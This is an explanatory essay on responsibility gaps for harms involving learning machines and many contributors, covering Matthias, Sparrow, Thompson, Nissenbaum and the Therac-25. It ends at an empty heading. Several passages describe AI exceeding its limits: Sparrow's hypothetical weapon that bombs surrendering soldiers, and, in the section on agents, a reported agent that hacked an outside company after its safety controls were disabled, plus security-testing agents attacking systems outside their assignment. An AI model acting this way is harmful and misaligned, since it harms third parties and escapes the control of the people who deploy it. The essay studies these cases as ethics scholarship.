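# Responsibility gaps from machine autonomy and from dispersed human contribution

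## What a responsibility gap is

A responsibility gap is a mismatch between the responsibility a harm seems to call for and the responsibility anyone can justly assign for it. Philosophers use the term for harms caused by companies, governments and other groups. Since a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias on learning machines, they have also used it for harms involving AI systems.

With AI, the mismatch can arise in two ways. A machine may act in a way that the people behind it could not predict or control, which produces a machine-autonomy gap. Or many people may each contribute too little, or know too little, to be responsible for the whole. This is called a many-hands gap, after the "problem of many hands", which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980. Real accidents often involve both, so it helps to start with invented cases that involve only one.

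In the first example, one developer, working entirely alone, builds a diagnostic system, trains it on medical scans and runs it for a clinic. The system keeps learning from each new scan. She has tested it thoroughly and watches its results as closely as anyone could ask. It later begins to miss a treatable kind of tumour, for reasons that no expert could have foreseen and no available test would have revealed, and a patient dies before anyone notices the problem.

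In the other case, a hundred lenders serve one district, and each uses a simple scoring rule that adds points for income, subtracts points for debts, and sets a pass mark. Every lender knows exactly what its rule will do with any application. One year, 80 of them raise the pass mark slightly, each for ordinary business reasons and without knowing what the others plan. Any one of these changes alone would have turned away a few applicants, who would have borrowed from another lender. Together, the changes cut the district off from credit, because the other 20 lenders are too small to lend to everyone turned away.

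### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if they meet two conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition requires that the person was able to influence what happened. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen.

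In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he does not seem to be to blame for her injury. But if he never bothered to read a warning sign above the button, his ignorance is itself his fault. Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance is no excuse, or at most a partial one. The phrase "should have known" covers this kind of ignorance.

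Philosophers disagree about how specific the foresight must be. Some think John must have believed that an injury of this particular kind might follow, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. In the clinic case, the developer knew, like everyone who builds such systems, that hers would sometimes be wrong, but she had no way to know that it would be wrong in this way. Whether she was ignorant in the relevant sense depends on how specific the required belief is.

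A person can have control at one moment and lack it at the next. Someone who is very drunk may be unable to control what he does, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, count him as indirectly to blame for a mishap he could have prevented while still sober. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, goes further and concludes that responsibility does not require control over events once they are under way. In its example, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but is responsible because they knew of the risk and chose to drive. One can also read the example more conservatively, since the driver did control whether to get into the car. On either reading, losing control at the end does not by itself excuse a person.

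Each lender has complete control over its own pass mark, but no lender controls whether the district has credit.

### Causes, blame, answers and payment

The word "responsible" covers several relations, and in practice one can hold without another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts them with a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

The least demanding kind is causal responsibility. A person or a storm can have it by being a cause of the outcome, even if not the only cause or the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. Suppose the district would have lost its credit once any 60 lenders tightened. Any one of the 80 lenders forms a sufficient set with 59 of the others, and that set would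 no longer be sufficient without it. So every one of the 80 is a cause of the loss, even though the loss would have happened without it.

A person can cause harm without clearly being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If she had no reason to expect an explosion, her blameworthiness is open to question. Blameworthiness means deserving blame for a wrong done with intent, knowledge or carelessness. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say it requires a moral agent (one who can recognise moral reasons and act on them), causal control over the action or its consequence, and actual or expected knowledge. A person who has done something normally wrong may still have a defence. A justification is a weightier obligation, as when someone breaks a promise to help a friend move house because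 his mother needs urgent care. An excuse is a feature of the situation, such as coercion or innocent ignorance. An exemption applies to those who are not moral agents, such as small children. The developer in the clinic would plead an excuse, while her system would be exempt because it is not a moral agent.

A person is answerable when others can fairly demand that she explain and justify her part, whether or not she was at fault. A patient's family can reasonably ask the developer how she tested the system and why she let it go on learning, and she may have good answers. Philosophers disagree about how separate answerability is from blame. David Shoemaker treats owing an explanation and deserving blame as distinct kinds of responsibility, while Angela Smith has argued that all kinds of responsibility are forms of answerability. Porter and colleagues hold that the demand for reasons depends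 on control and reasonable foresight. On their conditions, the developer would answer for what she chose to do but would not be morally responsible for the death itself.

Liability, finally, is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm. It sometimes depends on fault. In negligence, for example, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. But the law also has strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, and vicarious liability, under which an employer typically pays for wrongs an employee committed. A court could therefore order a blameless person to pay.

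Most of the debate about responsibility gaps concerns blameworthiness, but Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, also allows for gaps in answerability and notes that one kind of gap can exist without the other. For example, a full explanation from the developer might satisfy the family's demand for reasons without changing their sense that someone ought to bear the blame.

### The mismatch, and why a storm leaves none

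Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories allow us to attribute to anyone, singly or together, and the responsibility that robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. The idea comes from Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, who gave two conditions. First, it must seem fitting to hold one or more people to account for something to some degree, D. Second, either it is not fitting to hold anyone to account, or it is fitting to hold some people to account but the extent to which each is individually accountable does not match D. Da Silva reads these as necessary conditions and is not sure that they were also meant to be sufficient.

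The second half of that "either/or" matters because, in many of the standard cases, some people plainly did something wrong, but what they did seems too minor to account for what happened.

Now consider a storm that destroys a house after everyone who could have limited the damage did all they reasonably could. Nobody is responsible for the loss, and yet there is no gap. The owner may well look for someone to hold responsible, and one can understand why, but all sides in the debate agree that this would be unreasonable. D is zero. The responsibility available is also zero, so nothing is missing. (If the town had let its flood wall rot, the demand for responsibility would come back, and probably so would someone to meet it.)

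Much therefore depends on the first condition. A patient's death and a blameless developer amount to a gap in the clinic only if somebody ought to bear responsibility for the death. A critic can reply that a failure nobody could foresee is more like the storm than it seems. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who deny that there are any responsibility gaps, argue that some of the alleged cases were accidents for which nobody was to blame. In others, they argue, someone is indirectly to blame, like the drunk who chose to drink while sober.

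Some definitions are narrower. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* describes the feared gap as a situation in which no one is morally responsible for harm caused by AI, because no one meets both the control and the knowledge condition. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a gap exists exactly when an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting but no human being can be blamed for it. They count organisations as well as machines as artificial agents, provided they can reason and decide for themselves. The 80 lenders together are not such an agent, because they have no common board and never made a joint decision, and their scoring rules are only tools. The lenders case therefore could not be a gap under this definition, however little blame could be assigned, whereas the mismatch definition leaves the question open.

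### Two things that resemble a gap in blame

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes a true responsibility gap, in which no one is to blame for a harm, from a case in which someone is to blame but can't be identified. The paper's example of the second is a person who steps in chewing gum and can't find out who dropped it.

There is also no responsibility gap when everyone knows who is to blame but nobody can sue them, for example because the company has gone bankrupt or the time limit for claims has run out. The victim has no remedy, but someone is still to blame. There would also be no gap if the developer in the clinic case had skipped a standard test and deleted the records. She would be to blame, even though investigators might never be able to prove it and her case would look just like the original one from outside.

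If investigators who knew everything could settle who is to blame and for how much, the problem is one of evidence. This test is hard to apply to the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts identified no individual as seriously enough at fault for a similarly serious penalty. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose account Da Silva quotes, considers this a real deficit of responsibility. The Cambridge chapter considers it a problem of evidence, because a crew member slept while the doors stood open, someone else failed to check them, the designers also made mistakes, and nobody can work out how much blame each of them bears. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) considers the existing concept defective and proposes replacing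 it with two, one for the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and one for control that is in the wrong place.

A duty gap exists when no one has a duty to prevent or repair a harm, which is different from there being no one to blame for it. *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* (Collins 2017) studies cases in which a group has caused a harm that needs a remedy, but no member did anything serious enough to acquire a duty to provide one. One of Collins's examples is the Air New Zealand jet that flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, killing 257 people. The inquiry attributed the mistake less to the people who made it than to the airline's procedures. Another example is climate change, to which millions of drivers, flyers and meat-eaters each contribute a minute amount.

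Besides asking who is to blame for what they did, we can ask who has a duty to act now. Collins thinks that duty gaps arise out of responsibility gaps but are easier to deal with, because a person can acquire a duty to help without having been at fault or in control. There seems to be no duty gap in the clinic case, since once the developer learns of the missed tumours, she surely has to switch the system off and warn the other patients, even if she is not to blame. The lending case is harder. The district needs credit, but it is far from obvious that any one firm has a duty to restore it, especially since a single lender that lowered its pass mark again could help only a few applicants.

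### What is missing in each case

The developer lacks foresight. She could not have known that the system would fail in this way, so she had no opportunity to step in before the patient died. She did have control earlier, when she chose to build a system that keeps learning and to run it in a clinic. Nothing else is missing, because we know who she is and she has no colleagues with whom to divide the responsibility.

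The lenders, by contrast, understand their rules perfectly and can change them at will. But each lacks power over the result, since the district would have lost its credit whatever that one lender did. Each also did not know what the 79 other firms were about to do, which is a different kind of ignorance from the developer's. And each did very little. Even a lender that had known all about the other 79 would have raised a pass mark by only a few points, which is minor compared with a whole district losing its credit.

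## How an unpredictable machine can leave no one responsible

The developer in the clinic case has the excuse that nobody could have known. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the people who make and run learning machines will increasingly have this excuse. His examples include lifts, a robot pet and an early cancer classifier. Philosophers still discuss responsibility for AI largely in his terms.

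### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, whose manufacturers specify what they do in normal use. The operator can therefore use the machine with predictable results, and she accepts responsibility for those results by switching it on. The manufacturer is responsible only if the machine departs from its specification. So a man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because ordinary candles don't explode.

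Learning machines upset this arrangement. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. We can justly hold someone responsible for something only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.
2. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
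3. So we cannot justly hold either of them responsible for what it does there.
4. Society must therefore either stop using such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Matthias doesn't think giving up the machines is realistic, because tasks such as planetary exploration and medical diagnosis are too complicated for programs with fixed rules. He wants a new moral and legal approach to the gap.

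He counts knowledge as part of control and discusses moral and legal responsibility together. Since liability need not depend on fault, the argument is much more convincing about blame than about liability.

One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars. In the first version, a technician steers it from Earth with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. Then he imagines a vehicle that learns. It films the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult parts. This vehicle also falls into a hole, but the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle was relying on data it had collected only after landing.

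Nobody is responsible for the loss of either vehicle, so it isn't obvious why only one of them should count as a gap. Perhaps neither does, since a lost vehicle hardly calls for someone to blame. The robot pet is a better example in this respect, because it runs into a small child and injures him after learning that galloping saves its battery.

The example closest to clinical practice is a program by Zhou and colleagues that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. It is meant for places with no experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas, so nobody there can check its diagnoses. Its makers designed it to miss very few cancers, but this meant accepting more false alarms, which can cause healthy patients great distress and expense. Matthias thinks we cannot justly blame the programmer, who did the best he could, as long as everyone knew the program's limits beforehand.

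That may well be right, but the case illustrates the argument poorly. The programmer foresaw the false alarms and accepted them in exchange for fewer missed cancers. If he is blameless, it is mainly because this was a good trade, not because the program was unpredictable. Matthias comes close to saying so in a footnote, where he describes society as choosing a risky technology because the benefits outweigh the risks.

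### How the programmer loses control

Matthias uses a short history of programming to explain why the maker of a machine may be unable to predict its behavior. At each stage, the programmer gives up a little more control.

A programmer who writes every instruction by hand can read the whole program, explain it to someone else and correct any line, so every error is hers. An expert system draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, for example to diagnose a faulty motor. Its programmer no longer decides the order in which the machine applies the rules, but she can still read and change each one.

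Training a neural network adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Whatever the network has learned is spread across those weights, not written as rules that someone could read. Its trainer can test it on particular cases, but she can't look up what it has learned or, more worryingly, what it has failed to learn.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from the results of its own actions, also removes the boundary between training and use. If an office tower hosts a week-long conference on its 34th floor, a good lift system would learn to wait there and then unlearn this once the conference was over. It can do this only by trying things out, so some errors are unavoidable. Because the system keeps learning, tests run on Monday may not describe how it behaves on Friday. An engineer may be able to prove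 that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but not know whether a particular executive will wait half an hour one morning and miss a meeting.

Matthias adds two further stages, genetic programming and autonomous agents. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program, so machine-made code stands between the programmer and the result. Autonomous agents act where their makers can't see them, so a maker may learn of a fault only long after it has done its damage. As the programmer's influence on the machine shrinks, the influence of its surroundings grows, including that of everyone who uses it.

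### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering each party who might be held responsible and ruling them all out. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. There was no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. The machine had reasons, though not good ones; perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the machine does it.

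Sparrow accepts that the programmers would be responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

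The commander seems a more promising candidate, but if a weapon really chooses its own targets, at some point it becomes unfair to hold the commander responsible for what it does. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells may land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow concedes that if "autonomous" meant only "unpredictable", this comparison might be close enough, and the commander would be responsible for the bombing as well. But armies want autonomous weapons because the weapons can pick their own targets, perhaps more reliably than a person could. If a weapon really does choose, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it.

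The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that we could punish a machine only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. If we later found out that it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. He doubts that machines will ever be like this. Any that were would be moral persons, and sending them to war to spare human soldiers would have little point, because their deaths would matter just as much.

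Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that a soldier or machine can be too independent for its superiors to be responsible for what it does, yet not be responsible itself. Their commanders don't fully control them, and the children don't understand the moral meaning of what they do well enough to deserve punishment. He expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

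The remark about artillery shows where Sparrow differs from Matthias. Matthias thinks a machine that nobody could predict is enough to leave no one responsible, while Sparrow thinks the machine must also be making its own choices. Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) contends that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent presupposition, and it does sound odd to say that a machine chose to kill these men but that the choice was nobody's fault. The case of child soldiers is some evidence that the idea is coherent, but weaker evidence that it applies to machines, because a child plainly has a mind of its own. Many people would also say that whoever armed the child is to blame for the killings.

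### Why the machine must be a minimal agent

Johannes Himmelreich has turned this region between tool and person into a definition, which Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, quotes and criticises. According to Himmelreich, there is a responsibility gap if and only if

1. a merely minimal agent does something,
2. no one is responsible for it, and
3. if a human person had done it, that person would have been responsible.

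A merely minimal agent can form something like beliefs, make decisions and act on them, but it can't be morally responsible for what it does. A responsibility gap can open only if the weapon is an agent of this kind. If the weapon is simply a tool, like a rifle, the only one who acts is the person who fires it, and if it goes off by itself, any death is either an accident or the result of somebody's bad workmanship. If the weapon is a full moral agent, it is to blame, just as a human soldier would be, so there is no gap.

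The comparison with a human person is the reason to think that somebody *should* be responsible. Königs objects that the comparison gives no definite answer. For anything a machine does, we can imagine one person who does the same thing and is responsible, and another who isn't, perhaps because someone had deceived her. The answer depends on how much the imagined person knows and how careful she is, and the definition doesn't specify either.

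### Choosing to run the risk

A natural reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people who release a machine they know is unpredictable are taking a risk, and that people are responsible for the risks they take.

Himmelreich argues that a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region controls whether anyone faces the risk of being bombed, even though the commander doesn't control whether the weapon bombs a particular target. Without the order, nothing would be bombed. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which one dies, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason.

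Unlike the killer, most people who release AI systems don't want anyone to die. So Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to reach an injured climber. Everyone knows the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader has to answer for the decision and may owe the families an apology. Whether the leader is also to blame depends on the evidence and on whether the risk was reasonable.

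Königs reaches much the same view with a case that closely resembles the clinic. An engineer designs, builds and operates an autonomous vehicle alone. She can't predict precisely what it will do, and she makes no effort to identify or reduce the dangers. When it injures bystanders, she is clearly to blame, however autonomous it was, and she would be even more to blame if she had known that the risk was high. Königs concludes that a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or meant any harm.

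Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote. He allows that the manufacturer of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he calls that a different point and adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell. He is right that responsibility for taking a risk differs from responsibility for the harm that results. If the risk was worth taking and the maker did everything she reasonably could, there is nothing to blame her for. The reply therefore closes the gap only where someone was careless, which is probably a large share of real cases.

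Königs raises a further challenge for those who believe in the gap. A careful engineer is also not to blame when an ordinary machine fails in an unforeseeable way. He thinks nobody has identified what we would excuse because a machine is autonomous but would otherwise condemn.

According to Matthias, a programmer could have found an error in a hand-written program by reading the code, whereas someone who trains a neural network can do everything right and still miss the problem. The contrast is less sharp than he makes it, because much real software is too long for anyone to read in full. If the contrast holds, autonomy increases the number of harms that happen even though everyone was careful. That would be enough for Matthias's argument, even though autonomy wouldn't excuse anyone who was careless.

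### Unpredictable in detail, predictable in kind

People may know what sort of failure to expect from a system even if they can't say when it will fail or how badly. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that machine learning failures in general grow out of human intentions and the environment in which people trained the system, even though their exact timing and size may be unpredictable. The law already deals with such indirect connections when a child or a domestic animal causes damage. For example, an owner who knows that their dog bites should keep it on a lead, even though they can't predict whom it will bite.

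Matthias answers this in a footnote too. He grants that we can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, but says that a statistic doesn't guarantee against error and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. This seems too quick, because we often blame people on the basis of probabilities. We blame people who store explosives or drive when tired, for example, though they can't predict a particular accident either.

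A better reply is that the kind of failure foreseen must be narrow enough to guide someone who wants to prevent it. If it were enough to foresee that something will go wrong somehow, no inventor could ever plead ignorance. A developer who foresees only that the system may make mistakes doesn't know what to do about them, but if she foresees that it may stop detecting a type of tumour it used to detect, she can set aside some old scans and test the system on them every week.

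Foreseeing a kind of harm isn't sufficient for blame, either. A surgeon may know that one in a hundred patients will die of a certain operation and be blameless when one does. But Porter (2021), in a thesis on autonomous systems, observes that unforeseen harms make it more plausible that people fail the control and knowledge conditions. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many harms are unforeseen, and that number can fall as people gain experience.

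### Whether anything is missing

Even if no human is to blame for some harms, one can still deny that this leaves a responsibility gap, or that the gap matters.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that machines create a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as follows. If we can trace responsibility to some human being, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then the demand for a culprit was a mistake, and there is still no gap.

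Tigard also thinks that responsibility has several forms and that they don't all disappear together. We can still ask people to explain their decisions, which is the form called answerability. Kiener believes AI creates an abundance of answerability rather than a gap. Tigard says we can even hold a machine to account in a limited way, by imposing sanctions on it and correcting its behaviour. But retraining a machine is a repair, and it is hard to see how it could satisfy anyone who wanted somebody to bear the blame.

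The dilemma is more troubling for believers in the gap, but it overlooks the possibility that a demand is reasonable even though nobody can meet it. Sparrow's bombing seems to be such a case. Wanting someone to stand trial for killing men who were trying to surrender isn't confused in the way that wanting to put a storm on trial would be. But Tigard's diagnosis seems right for the lost Mars vehicle or the late lift.

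Part of this disagreement is older than AI. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Oimann and Tollon sort philosophers by whether they think people are responsible because of capacities such as control, or because others appropriately hold them responsible. Sparrow starts from capacities, as do some of the people who deny the gap. Others who deny it start from our practices of holding people responsible. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and believes in the gap. If they are right, learning more about machines won't settle the disagreement between some of these philosophers.

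Königs is willing to accept that gaps exist but doubts that they do any harm. He argues that they don't remove the incentive to be careful, as is commonly feared, because they arise only when people have been careful. We can still blame and punish the careless, so people have as much reason as ever to take care. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on being able to tell careful people from careless ones. That may be hard when the system is opaque and only its builders understand its history, because careless developers can also claim that nobody could have known what would happen.

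In war, Königs points out, an army can spare civilians and use no more force than it needs whether or not anyone is responsible for the deaths. Sparrow thinks respect for the enemy requires more, and that killing people when nobody is responsible treats them like vermin. Königs replies that an army can show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence, and that saving even one life matters more than sending a message. His reply is persuasive if responsibility is only a way of expressing respect. But Sparrow also says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what their reasons were, and they can't learn this from a monument.

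Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about a word. Königs defines a gap as a case in which no one is responsible because of the machine's autonomy, and he treats the demand for a culprit as optional. The mismatch definition requires that someone ought to be responsible, which makes a gap a problem by definition. Königs recognises this and says that, on such a definition, he would be claiming that there are no gaps.

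Danaher goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He has in mind tragic choices, in which someone can meet one serious obligation only by failing another. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50, can save only one of them, and will feel tainted by the decision whichever she saves. People cope by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by passing the choice to somebody else, or by choosing and living with the consequences. Nobody has to carry that burden if a machine makes the choice and we don't then insist on holding a person responsible.

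Danaher says that this is only sometimes a good thing, and that some systems make the burden heavier. For instance, somebody has to decide how the machine will rank the patients, and may find that just as painful. The argument also doesn't extend to most of the harms that worry people about AI, such as the robot pet knocking the child over, where the machine wasn't sparing anyone a terrible decision.

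### What AI agents change

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to agents, reasoning that because no user, developer or deployer has complete control over an agent, it is hard to blame any one individual for what the agent does.

Agents strengthen his claim about control. A learning lift can only go up and down, while an agent with internet access can do much of what a person can do at a keyboard, often before anyone has looked at what it is doing. But responsibility does not require *complete* control, which no driver has over a car.

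*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) gives a more careful version of this argument. It discusses agents that test a computer system's defences by attacking it. Even if the maker of such an agent builds in the best available safeguards against attacking systems outside its assignment, the agent may still attack one and cause harm. The maker is then still one of the causes, and may still have a maker's responsibilities, but the case for blame is weaker.

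Matthias's claim about foresight, by contrast, has become harder to defend because the ways agents fail are now familiar. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* mentions an agent that hacked an outside company after an operator disabled its safety controls and told it only to score well on a security benchmark. Anyone who gives an agent a narrow goal and few restrictions today can expect this kind of failure, even if they can't predict which company will be affected.

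Developers' documents may also count against them. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that in product liability cases, manufacturers' internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of the hazards they knew or could have known about. It proposes treating an AI system's predictions the same way, and many commercial systems already produce risk scores or flag suspicious outputs. If a company's risk assessment says that its agent may exceed its permissions, the company can't credibly claim afterwards that nobody expected this.

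So developers often have a better excuse than in 2004 when they say they couldn't have stopped a failure, but a worse one when they say they couldn't have expected it. A developer who expects a certain kind of failure, and knows she won't be able to stop it once the agent is running, has to deal with it beforehand. She can restrict what the agent has access to, release it to fewer people, or wait, so she has more options than giving up the machines or accepting the gap. If she does none of these things and has no good reason, she is to blame for the release. The gap remains mostly in cases where a careful developer's agent fails in a new way.

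### The developer in the clinic

The developer in the clinic case seems to be in this position. But although she was careful, she could have frozen the system instead of letting it keep learning, and tested every new version before using it on patients.

Whether she should have done so depends on facts that the case leaves open. If the continued learning was catching many tumours that a frozen system would have missed, she took a reasonable risk. If it brought hardly any benefit, she risked her patients' lives without good reason, and she is to blame even though she couldn't have predicted this failure. And if other learning systems had already lost the ability to detect certain tumours, she should have expected this kind of failure, even if no expert could have explained why it would happen to hers.

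If the risk was reasonable and the failure was new, nobody is to blame for the patient's death, but it doesn't follow that there is a responsibility gap. A human radiologist might, after years of good work, gradually stop recognising one kind of tumour, for reasons that neither she nor her colleagues could have discovered in time. Most people would probably call this a tragedy and not blame her. If so, the program's failure doesn't meet Himmelreich's conditions, and it is doubtful whether a program that only labels scans is an agent in his sense. Someone who thinks that somebody is always to blame when a patient dies from a treatable tumour will disagree, but would then have to blame the radiologist too, or explain why her case is different.

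The bombing in Sparrow's example easily passes the same test, since a human pilot who knowingly killed surrendering soldiers would be a war criminal. A machine-autonomy gap is therefore most plausible when a machine does something that would be seriously wrong if a person did it, and much less plausible when it makes a mistake that a conscientious person might also have made.

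## How many small contributions can leave no one responsible

The 80 lenders, unlike the developer in the clinic, can't claim that a machine did something nobody expected, because each scoring rule did what its owner intended. If nobody bears enough responsibility for the district's loss, that must be because of how the 80 decisions combine.

Dennis Thompson, who named the problem of many hands, argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. He thinks more evidence would not always solve the problem.

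### Blaming the leader, or blaming everyone

One simple answer is to hold whoever is at the top responsible for everything the organisation does. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the 1980 article, links this hierarchical answer to the sociologist Max Weber. Thompson objects that leaders have only limited control over the people below them, so we may blame someone who could not have prevented the harm. The hierarchical answer can also benefit leaders. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that political leaders who publicly "take responsibility" for a failure usually suffer little for it, and that the gesture often ends the search for whoever was at fault.

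Holding the organisation responsible as a whole is another simple answer, but it makes an official who argued against a disastrous policy as guilty, or as innocent, as the one who pushed it through. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, adds that punishing an organisation still involves individuals, because its members bear its punishment and somebody has to carry out the reforms. He does not object to fining organisations, but he thinks fines alone are not enough.

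Neither answer even gets started with the lenders, who have no common leader and don't form an organisation.

Thompson prefers to keep asking about individual responsibility. In his view, a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her act or omission was a cause of it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He then examines the excuses officials commonly offer.

### "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have"

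An official may say that if she had refused, someone else would have taken her place. In an organisation this is often true, because one official can usually replace another. Thompson replies that if this excuses one official, it excuses all of them, because each can point to others who would have done the same, and then no one is responsible.

This doesn't quite refute the excuse, because anyone who believes in many-hands gaps already accepts that sometimes no one is responsible, and will see Thompson's reply as an explanation of how that happens. The reply does show how much depends on what we mean by a cause, which the lenders case will make clearer.

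The excuse is stronger when the replacement would have been worse. According to Wikisum, Thompson's example is Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep it from someone who would have done more evil. Other officials say the matter was not their job. An adviser may say this because someone else made the final decision, but the strength of the excuse depends on how much influence the adviser had.

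Officials also plead ignorance. Thompson accepts this excuse only if they did not avoid finding out and were not negligent. An oil executive cannot use it if she should have known that drilling teams under pressure to finish quickly tend to neglect safety, even if she did not foresee that a particular team would skip a particular procedure.

"I had no choice" usually means all the choices were bad. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, for example, but they could still have insisted that the companies spend more on safety.

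Thompson thinks we can find many more people who are responsible if we also describe outcomes more narrowly. In April 2010, a BP drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. It may be impossible to name one person who caused the environmental damage, but much easier to name those who failed to take the usual precautions at the well.

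Even so, Thompson concludes that once we have given everyone their proper share of blame, the size of the disaster still exceeds the sum of what the individuals did. This excess is a many-hands gap. He offers no scale for adding up people's faults, however, so his conclusion is a judgement. It's plausible for an oil spill, where a few hurried but fairly ordinary decisions can ruin a coastline.

### Nissenbaum and the Therac-25

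Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996. As *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains, she took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily. She called them accountable if they step forward to answer for it. Her worry was that computers would lead to more and more harms for which nobody stepped forward, sometimes because people were honestly puzzled and sometimes because they preferred not to. She identified four barriers to accountability:

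- **Many hands.** When many people have worked on a system, it is hard to see whose work caused the harm.
- **Bugs.** Developers describe errors as an unavoidable part of software, so nobody asks whether a particular error was somebody's fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine as if it were a moral agent and overlook the human beings behind it.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies own software and profit from it, but disclaim responsibility in terms of service that customers have to accept.

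Nissenbaum was writing about ordinary programs, and she regarded blaming bugs or the computer as a way for people to avoid responsibility they actually had. Developers who do this can sound like Matthias, since they also trace the harm to the machine.

One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), it gave six patients massive overdoses within two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three of them. The software contained errors, and the makers had tested it inadequately and exaggerated its reliability. The interface also displayed many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. One operator testified that she had got used to ignoring them, and so she failed to notice that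 the machine was about to give an overdose. Nobody properly investigated the accident reports.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person. Each person's actions or neglect might not have killed anyone without the other failures. Even so, several of them could and should have acted differently. If there was a responsibility gap, it was the disproportion between their fairly ordinary failings and three deaths.

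The Therac-25 did not learn. It ran the same program for every patient, and anyone who looked in the right place could have found its errors. The involvement of many people can therefore create a responsibility gap even when the machine isn't autonomous. This can happen in three main ways: each person's share may be too small to seem to matter, each person may lack part of the knowledge, or no individual may have been able to change the result by holding back.

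### When each share is tiny

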